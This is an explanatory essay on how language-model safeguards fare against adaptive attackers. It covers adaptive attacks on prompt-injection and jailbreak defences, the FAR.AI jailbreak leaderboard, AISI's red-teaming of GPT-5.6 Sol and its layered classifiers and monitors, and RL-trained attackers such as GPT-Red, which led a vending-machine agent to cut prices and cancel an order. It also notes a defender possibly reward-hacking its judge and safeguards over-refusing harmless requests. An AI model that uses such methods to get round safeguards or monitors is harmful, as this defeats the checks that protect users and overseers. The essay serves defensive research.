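Howe's classifiers learned to resist gibberish at the end of a text, then failed when the researchers moved it to the beginning. Many defences for language models also fail when the attack changes, but their published results rarely showed this because most researchers tested them only on existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) developed new attacks against each of twelve such defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

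### Why old attacks give flattering scores

A typical evaluation runs a published collection of attacks against the defended model and reports how many succeed. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the attacks in the collection, and let $s(x)$ be the probability that attack $x$ succeeds. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i) \;\le\; \max_{i} s(x_i) \;\le\; \max_{x} s(x)$$

Most papers report the score on the left-hand side, but worst-case robustness depends on the right-hand side, the success rate of the best possible attack.

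The average success rate of a fixed collection of attacks can be very different from the success rate of an attacker who adapts. Suppose a collection contains 100 attacks, of which 99 always fail and one always works. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time. Even if all 100 fail, the collection contains only attacks that somebody has already written, and an attacker could write a new one.

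The collection of jailbreak prompts isn't a fair sample of possible attacks, either. People wrote the prompts to beat older models, and developers often build the defence using the same prompts or similar ones. Similarly, in Go, the patched KataGo beat the pass adversary in all 1,600 games and then lost to the cyclic adversary.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes scores of this kind. On a set of known prompt injections hidden in data from connected apps, GPT-5.1 resisted 65% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, resisted all of them. On a stronger set aimed at web search and function calls, the figure rose from 42% to 91%. These scores give little indication of how well the models would resist attacks nobody has tried yet. OpenAI has since added tests with GPT-Red, an attacker it trained for the purpose.

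Some researchers test their defences with an automatic attack such as GCG, but usually with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than standard practice in research on adversarial examples ten years earlier.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues' own attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them against the defended model, and uses the most promising ones to propose the next batch. They ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

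For each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to work:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
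| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate classifier | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

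The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper reported 2% on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI assistants that use tools. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's ready-made attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate was as low as 1%.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the defences most comparable to the retrained robots and KataGo, because all three train the model on examples of attacks. New attacks beat them almost every time. Nasr and colleagues point out that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks had also failed. Only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model brought meaningful robustness, and only to the kind of attack it generated. KataGo's nine rounds of adversarial training were a slow version of this process. KataGo still lost, and the language-model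 defences had received less thorough training.

The filters, by contrast, failed because many successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. A filter that blocked them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences did.

MELON is a defence that depends partly on secrecy. It runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same actions both times, the instructions must have come from the document. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

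These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. They also don't measure how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the classifier's confidence score after every attempt, and nobody blocked the attacker's account. A real attacker might give up long before reaching 95%, but if a defence depends on that, its developers have to show how much effort an attack takes, and most of the original papers didn't.

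On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. This shows that a defence can survive an automatic attack and still have weaknesses that people will find. It doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program, because the comparison is between one program and hundreds of people.

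### Attacks that carry over between models

In Go, someone who had learned the cyclic attack on one program could use it on another. The best-known early evidence of transfer between language models dates from 2023, when Andy Zou and others used their new method, GCG, to optimise strings of gibberish on openly available models and found that the strings also worked on closed commercial ones. An attacker therefore didn't need the target model's weights. Huang and colleagues had found the same with Atari agents six years earlier.

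This approach had become less attractive by 2025. The original GCG sends the model 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, to find 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues still found gradient attacks unreliable and recommended methods that work directly with ordinary text. Only about a fifth of the mathematics problems that Rajeev and colleagues altered to fool DeepSeek's V3 transferred to R1.

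By 2026, the idea behind an attack was the most useful thing to carry from one model to another. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI built a toolkit from 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly taken from papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of the techniques because companies tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts but often don't block the underlying trick. In Go, too, the idea carried over better than the exact attack. Kellin Pelrine, who beat several Go programs by hand, helps lead the FAR.AI project with Adam Gleave.

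### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, also tests transfer on a large scale, because the researchers ran the same attacks on every model. They combined the 67 techniques at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced jailbreaker put together another 500 by hand. They didn't tune either set to a particular model.

The researchers tested attacks on requests generated by language models. There were 360 requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped the attacks that did badly.

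| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Attacks carried over easily between Grok and Gemini. Some techniques raised the success rate on both models in every domain, while others helped only in some. But none of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Go, by contrast, the cyclic attack worked on every strong program that people are known to have tried it on. An attacker whom Claude refuses can still take the same request to a weaker model such as Grok.

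Experience made attacks much more successful. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random attacks, so Timm and colleagues think the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. A person can evidently learn which techniques work and apply them to a model she hasn't practised on, provided its defences are weak.

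A newer version of a model isn't always harder to attack. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

The zeros for Claude and GPT don't rule out a large number of undiscovered attacks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the usual 95% upper limit on the share that would work is about 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

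The automatic judges may also have missed some successful attacks. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the judges had wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the judges missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% score needed to count, and one that worked on 80% would fall short.

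The main limit is that every attack was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that keep changing an attack based on the model's answers because they cost too much to run at this scale, though they say these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI's post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

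### GPT-5.6 Sol under adaptive attack

According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each round. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 1,500, fixed in advance | Developed against the current safeguards |
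| Feedback from the safeguards | None beyond the model's answers | Classifier labels, the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the rules |
| Task | Answering harmful requests in five domains | Included long cyber tasks carried out by an agent |
| Timing | Week of 13 July, after the model's release | Before the release on 9 July |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

This pattern would be expected if the safeguards stop fixed attacks better than adaptive ones, but other differences between the two tests could also produce it. Before FAR.AI began its test, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI also saw information that ordinary customers don't get and that would help an attacker a great deal. Measuring the effect of adaptation alone would require running fixed and adaptive attacks on the same version of the model with the same access.

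FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, but AISI found one in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

OpenAI says that it worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Something similar happened with KataGo, whose developers trained it to resist each attack they were shown and then saw a new version of the attack succeed. AISI's prediction is also credible because OpenAI published it about its own product.

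### Layers around the model

In the Go experiments, the victim consisted of a neural network and its search algorithm. A company like OpenAI puts several other systems around its language model, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

Refusal training, the innermost layer, teaches the model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. OpenAI tests this layer separately by running multi-turn jailbreaks against the model without its other safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on these tests, and its score on the company's test of refusing the most serious biological requests fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. Any large recent gain in robustness must therefore have come mostly from the other layers.

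Separate classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to send conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower model that reasons about whether the response breaks the rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it added a classifier that monitors the network's internal activations while the model writes. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check is complete. Anthropic also runs classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 to detect and block dangerous cyber uses.

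These classifiers use the advantage Gleave described, that it is hard to explain how to build a weapon without mentioning the weapon. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer doesn't automatically get that answer past a separate system.

How much each layer adds depends on whether it catches what the others miss. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to share mistakes. Its figures for the monitoring system suggest how hard this is. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system caught the following shares:

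| Domain | From the prompt | From the response | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure presumably counts a case as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the response. If the two checks made independent mistakes, they would both miss 1.3% of the biology cases (12.3% of 10.3%), but the system missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, independent checks would both miss 5.1%, but the system missed 19.4%, hardly better than the 20.2% it missed when checking only the response. It is unsurprising that the checks miss some of the same cases, since the same system does both. Layers that work in different ways may share fewer misses, but multiplying their error rates would probably still overstate the defence's strength.

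Safeguards that block more attacks also block more legitimate work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' did, and that this can hinder ordinary users. The company lets those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, and it gives some security researchers and biologists looser limits after checking who they are.

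*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. This is plausible, but the leaderboard tests each product as a whole, so it can't show how much any one layer contributed. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but most of the filters they tested were small classifiers, and none was a complete commercial system like OpenAI's.

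### A victim that changes during the attack

Unlike the frozen KataGo, a commercial model can become harder to attack while someone is attacking it, because its operator can ban suspicious accounts or change the safeguards.

Bans matter most when an attacker needs many harmful answers. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange gets past the safeguards with probability $q$, and a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing $n$ exchanges is

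$$q^{\,n}$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $n = 50$, this is 0.5%. But if the attacker can try again after each failure, she needs about 56 exchanges instead of 50, which is hardly an obstacle. Layered defence therefore depends heavily on noticing failed attempts and acting on them. Account bans can do this, although a determined attacker may have more than one account.

A universal jailbreak avoids this problem by making every exchange likely to succeed. With $q = 0.99$, the chance of completing all 50 exchanges rises to 61%. This is why OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only a single request. Some of the universal jailbreaks that AISI found kept working through long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

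Patching gives the defender another advantage. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations more than a month with GPT-5.6 before its release, and says it fixed everything they found.

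Whether patching is enough depends on how quickly attackers find replacements. Suppose an attacker needs time $T_f$ to find a jailbreak, the company needs time $T_p$ to discover and block it, and the attacker then starts again. She has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

$$\frac{T_p}{T_f + T_p}$$

If an attacker takes six hours to find a jailbreak and the defender takes three days to block it, the attacker has a working jailbreak 92% of the time. If finding one takes six weeks, this falls to 7%. AISI found many of its jailbreaks within hours, but it had more help than an ordinary attacker. A jailbreak used quietly may also go unnoticed for much longer than three days.

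### How much harder attacks have become

The clearest measure of progress is the time skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly reported that in AISI's tests this time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, which is probably at least a tenfold increase. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and their strength varied widely.

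GPT-5.6's safeguards don't clearly continue the trend, since AISI still often needed only hours to break them. But AISI had access to the monitor's reasoning and labels, so these times are hard to compare with earlier ones. If the safeguards hadn't improved, that extra information might have brought the time back down to minutes.

OpenAI also measured the computing power used in its automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 data-centre chip, or about 29,000 chip-days. The Go adversary that needed the most computing power took 7,337 chip-days on the older and slower V100, so OpenAI used far more computing power to look for attacks than the Go researchers could.

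The company tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards monitoring but not blocking, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking switched on, the attacker could complete 10%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, this fell to zero.

The fall from 10% to zero shows that OpenAI could stop this attack, but the attack was not adapted to the strengthened safeguards. The 10% is better evidence about adaptive attackers because it came from a search against the safeguards in place at the time. A similar search against the strengthened safeguards would show how much harder it is to find a new attack. OpenAI says it continues automatic testing while the model is in use, and its August update to GPT-5.6 Sol kept the same safeguards.

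FAR.AI's cost estimates show how much defences differ between models at a single moment. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost at least 240 times as much for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as for Grok 4.5. For cyberattacks alone, the estimate for Grok was $24. Even $14,000 isn't much to a criminal group. The estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and doesn't learn from failed attempts, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

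These jailbreak defences have done better than the Go defences did. One successful attack on the Go program that had been through nine rounds of training took less computing power than the original attack, although it worked only when the program's search was limited. Jailbreaking the best-defended language models now takes much more effort than it did at first, but nobody has shown that it takes more than a skilled and patient attacker can manage.

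### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Counting jailbreaks gives equal weight to a trick that gets one rude answer out of a model and one that lets a beginner automate a cyberattack. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

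In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities. The draft gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
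| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must keep steering it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

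The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it limits how high or low the final rating can be. Anthropic proposed a very similar system in July, after an incident that made Claude Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. The Forum is taking comments on its draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score high on capability gain, since they seemed to preserve the model's abilities. They might score low on ease of discovery because AISI had privileged access, but someone else might find the same jailbreaks without it. A rating can also go out of date quickly once a technique is public.

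According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak gets a capability score of 0 if it offers nothing that an attacker couldn't already get elsewhere, including from models with weaker safeguards. This sensibly directs attention to jailbreaks that give attackers something new. It also means that a jailbreak of a well-defended model could get a lower rating because a competitor had released an equally capable model that was easy to break.

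## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning against language models

Most of the attacks in the tests above came from people, fixed collections of prompts or search programs. The adversaries that beat KataGo were instead trained by reinforcement learning, over millions of games against one victim. The fifth claim drawn from Go was that attackers trained this way find weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary use. Ordinary use of chatbots already includes many deliberate attempts to break them.

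### From written tests to a game between models

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone else does. Paying people to do it is expensive. In 2022, Ethan Perez and others had one language model write test prompts for another. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note in *GPT-Red* (2026) that early attackers of this kind either had no special training or were trained on narrow goals in a few settings. In 2023, Ma and others made red-teaming a multi-round game between attacking and defending models.

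In 2025 Mickel Liu and others built Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Of these methods, it is the closest to KataGo's self-play. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026) that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. The model may also refuse to write attacks because of its safety training. Later systems therefore use separate models for the two roles.

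### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, its trained attacker, in July 2026. It mainly looks for prompt injections, though its training also included some jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues describe the training as a loop:

1. The training program samples an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from a population of models.
2. It chooses where the attacker may insert material, typically in the response from one of the defender's tools. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data, and some context, such as the user's latest message.
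3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it, within a limited number of queries. It submits a final version, and the program discards the earlier attempts.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't control. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
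6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. If the defender ignores the attack but abandons its user's task, both have failed. Counting this as a failure for the defender discourages the trivial defence of doing nothing.

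The attacker often learns more from a query than whether the attack worked. It may see everything the defender did and the probability the defender gave each token it wrote, which can show that a failed attack came close. KataGo's adversary could likewise learn from games it lost. An ordinary attacker wouldn't always get this much information.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. They don't give a figure for the computing power they used, but say it was about as much as OpenAI used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. They call the project the largest documented safety training run.

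### GPT-Red and victim-play

OpenAI calls its method self-play, but the attacker and defenders are separate models with different jobs. In some ways it is closer to victim-play, the method that beat KataGo:

| | Victim-play against KataGo | GPT-Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim during training | Frozen | Learns alongside the attacker |
| Number of victims | One at a time, in a fixed order | A population |
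| Roles | Separate networks playing by the same rules | Separate models with different tasks and rewards |
| Attacker's starting point | A small network with random weights | GPT-5.5 |
| Access to the victim | Network outputs for any position | Limited queries, often with token probabilities |
| Compute | 14% of the victim's training for the cyclic attack | About that of a recent GPT-5 model's reinforcement-learning stage |

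The choice between one victim and many changes what the attacker learns. Victim-play looks for the adversary $\pi_a$ that does best against a single victim $\pi_v$:

$$\max_{\pi_a} \; u(\pi_a, \pi_v)$$

With a population $D$ of defenders, the attacker instead maximises its average result:

$$\max_{\pi_a} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_v \sim D}\big[u(\pi_a, \pi_v)\big]$$

Suppose there are three defenders, and for each there is one attack that always works on it and never on the others. A fourth attack works 40% of the time on all three. An attacker trained against only one defender will learn the attack specific to that defender, which fails against the other two. An attacker trained against all three that can't tell them apart will learn the general attack, because each specific attack succeeds only a third of the time on average. If the attacker can query the defender first, it can work out which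 one it faces and succeed every time.

When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender that was also learning, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, the attacks that succeeded on one model did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

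The researchers also tried training only the attacker. This attacker did well against the defender it had trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to keep using one style of attack. They don't show the data for this finding, but it matches what happened in Go, where the pass adversary got worse against early KataGo networks as it specialised in beating the last one. Once an attacker can reliably beat a fixed opponent with one method, it gains little by learning another.

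This narrowness is a defect for OpenAI, which wants an attacker that can supply varied training data and test models that don't exist yet. It can be an advantage when measuring how exploitable one finished model is, because the best attack on that model may be useless against every other.

OpenAI also checked whether attacker and defender were cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, instead of improving. In a controlled experiment, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. In a cycle, some later attackers would have lost to defenders that earlier ones could beat. But the test covered only versions from a single type of task, and it can't reveal attacks that neither side ever tried.

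### OpenAI's results

All the measurements of GPT-Red come from its developer, OpenAI. The company keeps the model internal, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests with the same attacker.

The main comparison between GPT-Red and human red-teamers uses scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition. According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. The scenarios and goals differed from those it was trained on.

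Training accounts for only part of that gap. Wallace and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, even when both models made the same number of queries. The researchers add that people might find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce. Nasr and colleagues had earlier found that human contestants collectively beat an automatic search, but their study used different tasks and hundreds of people.

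GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier of ten new tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to lower the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

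These results support the claim that trained attackers find weaknesses that ordinary use misses. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct prompt injections that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had evidently released without knowing about the weakness or without fixing it. But Wallace and colleagues report that other researchers independently found the same class of attack at about the same time. The advantage of a trained attacker may therefore be speed and quantity more than an ability to find attacks that people couldn't.

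### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the training generalized beyond those attacks, the researchers trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out some entire datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs.

GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these held-out tests, and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red attacked it in the competition scenarios, with queries allowed, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. After a person fixed one grading mistake, the corrected results show that GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and that the training did not reduce its general abilities or make it refuse more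 legitimate requests.

The 0.05% success rate is an average over attempts, or about one success in 2,000. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since many may fail for the same reason, but the calculation shows how an attack can work despite a low average. GPT-5.6 still failed in a substantial share of cases in the harder held-out tests of the strongest attacks.

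A bigger problem is that GPT-5.6 was tested by the same attacker whose attacks it had trained on. In Go, too, the victim learned to beat each adversary it practised against, then lost to a new one. GPT-Red can use its queries to adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6 during a test. But OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it on GPT-5.6, and does not report training any attacker against the finished model.

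Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is "far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection is little evidence of its robustness in these areas. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, kept finding jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI tested the model without its surrounding safeguards, so a real attacker would face more obstacles than GPT-Red did.

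### AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues built AdvGame, a much smaller attacker-defender game first released in December 2025. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its basic meaning. The defender answers, and a third language model judges the result by comparing two answers and picking the better one. The researchers consider this harder for the players to exploit than scoring each answer separately.

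Paulus and colleagues avoid a zero-sum game, because the attacker could win one by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. In their game, the defender should steer the user towards safe information when a request is harmful and comply when it is harmless. The attacker wins if the defender swaps these responses, complying with a harmful request or deflecting a harmless one. The attacker therefore has to make one kind of request look like the other.

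The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite an attack after each failure, and GCG adds gibberish to the request.

| Attack | Original model | After Self-RedTeam | After AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed jailbreaks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
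| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam against attacks in ordinary language but no better against gibberish. The same pattern appeared with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, where GCG, which produces gibberish, succeeded 24.4% of the time and PAIR, which uses ordinary language, 9.1%. AdvGame penalises its attacker for moving away from ordinary language, so the defender never trained against anything like GCG. Paulus and colleagues chose this deliberately, reasoning that a separate filter can recognise gibberish. Even so, the defender became robust mainly to the kind of attack its training partner could produce.

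The method could also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. After AdvGame, Llama's compliance with a set of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

### MAGIC

In *MAGIC* (February 2026), Wen, He and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turns, freezing each while the other learned, much as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. Because the ordinary model often refused to write attacks, Wen and He's team first trained the attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies. The attacker later combined strategies in ways not found in those examples.

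Wen and colleagues also prove that at equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof counts a reply as unsafe if its reward is negative, and it assumes that the defender always has a safe reply available, such as a refusal. An equilibrium defender gives the highest-reward reply to each prompt, so it never chooses an unsafe one. The proof does not show that training will produce such a defender. Wen and colleagues say that computing the equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so their training only approximates it.

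In practice, their defender was much more robust to fixed attacks than to adaptive ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. Among adaptive attacks, PAIR still succeeded 25.3% of the time, TAP 35.6% and AutoDAN-Turbo 54.7%. In multi-turn conversations, attackers succeeded on 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

Some of the difference may come from the judges. The model that scored the defender during training also judged the fixed attacks, while GPT-4o judged the adaptive ones. On what appear to be the same plain requests, the two judges found harmful answers from the original model at similar rates, 25.0% and 25.6%. For the trained defender, the training judge found 1.9% and GPT-4o found 13.4%. Differences in the test set-up could explain this gap, but so could the defender having partly learned to satisfy its judge, which is the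 danger of reward hacking that Gleave and colleagues had described.

Wen and colleagues found that the attacker improved early in training and then had increasing difficulty finding effective attacks, which they interpret as the game approaching equilibrium. But in Go, weak adversaries made Tseng's defence look better than it was, so the difficulty may instead reflect a weak attacker.

### How much the learning attacker helped

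Both teams repeated their experiments with a fixed attacker, with different results. In AdvGame, training against a fixed attacker left the defender more vulnerable. Attacks from WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreak prompts, succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept learning. But they succeeded 69.6% of the time against the original model, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a learning attacker.

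In MAGIC, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 19.8% of the time against the defender trained in the full game, where the attacker also learns. They succeeded 12.7% of the time against defenders trained with a frozen attacker or with no attacker. But the full-game defender was more helpful. It complied with 96.8% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, compared with 49.6% for the defender trained without an attacker. A learning attacker may therefore help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even when it doesn't lower the attack success rate.

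### Whether a dedicated attacker repairs self-play

KataGo may have overlooked rings of stones because self-play failed to explore attacks on them. If so, a dedicated attacker might help, since it is rewarded for making the defender fail and doesn't have to be good at anything else. Training it against a population of defenders adds variety, because an attack that no longer works on one can still work on another. GPT-Red therefore supplies the varied attacks that self-play seems to have lacked.

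But training against a dedicated attacker was not enough in Go. The victim trained against one for nine rounds, and new adversaries still beat the final version, though only when its search was limited. If the cause is that rings come in too many varieties, training against an attacker helps only with the varieties that the attacker finds.

OpenAI's training differs from the Go program's in ways that could matter. It used many defenders and tasks, updated both sides continually instead of in nine long rounds, and had a far larger budget. GPT-5.6 also seems to have generalized better than the Go program, since it resisted most attacks in domains it hadn't trained on.

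GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5 and trained against closely related models, so it may overlook the same things they do, as KataGo's copies did. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by starting their adversary from random weights. GPT-Red did learn to break GPT-5.5, so it can find at least some of the weaknesses it might have inherited, but we can't tell from that how many it missed.

### A fresh attacker against a hardened model

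The direct test would be to harden a language model through this kind of game, freeze it, and train a new attacker against it from a different starting point. No published study appears to have done this. Paulus and Wen tested their finished defenders against outside attacks (PAIR, TAP and GCG), which had some success, but these methods search for prompts one request at a time and don't train an attacker.

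The closest experiments use models hardened in other ways. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a frozen model that its developers had taught to resist prompt injection. The attacker succeeded in 87% of single attempts, compared with 4% to 7% for fixed attacks and 5% for an attacker trained by a standard method.

Trained attackers do not always succeed, however. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two defences on five small reasoning models. Both use pairs of prompts, one clean and one containing an attack. One defence trains the model to give the same output for both prompts, and the other to have the same internal activations just before it answers. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each defended model.

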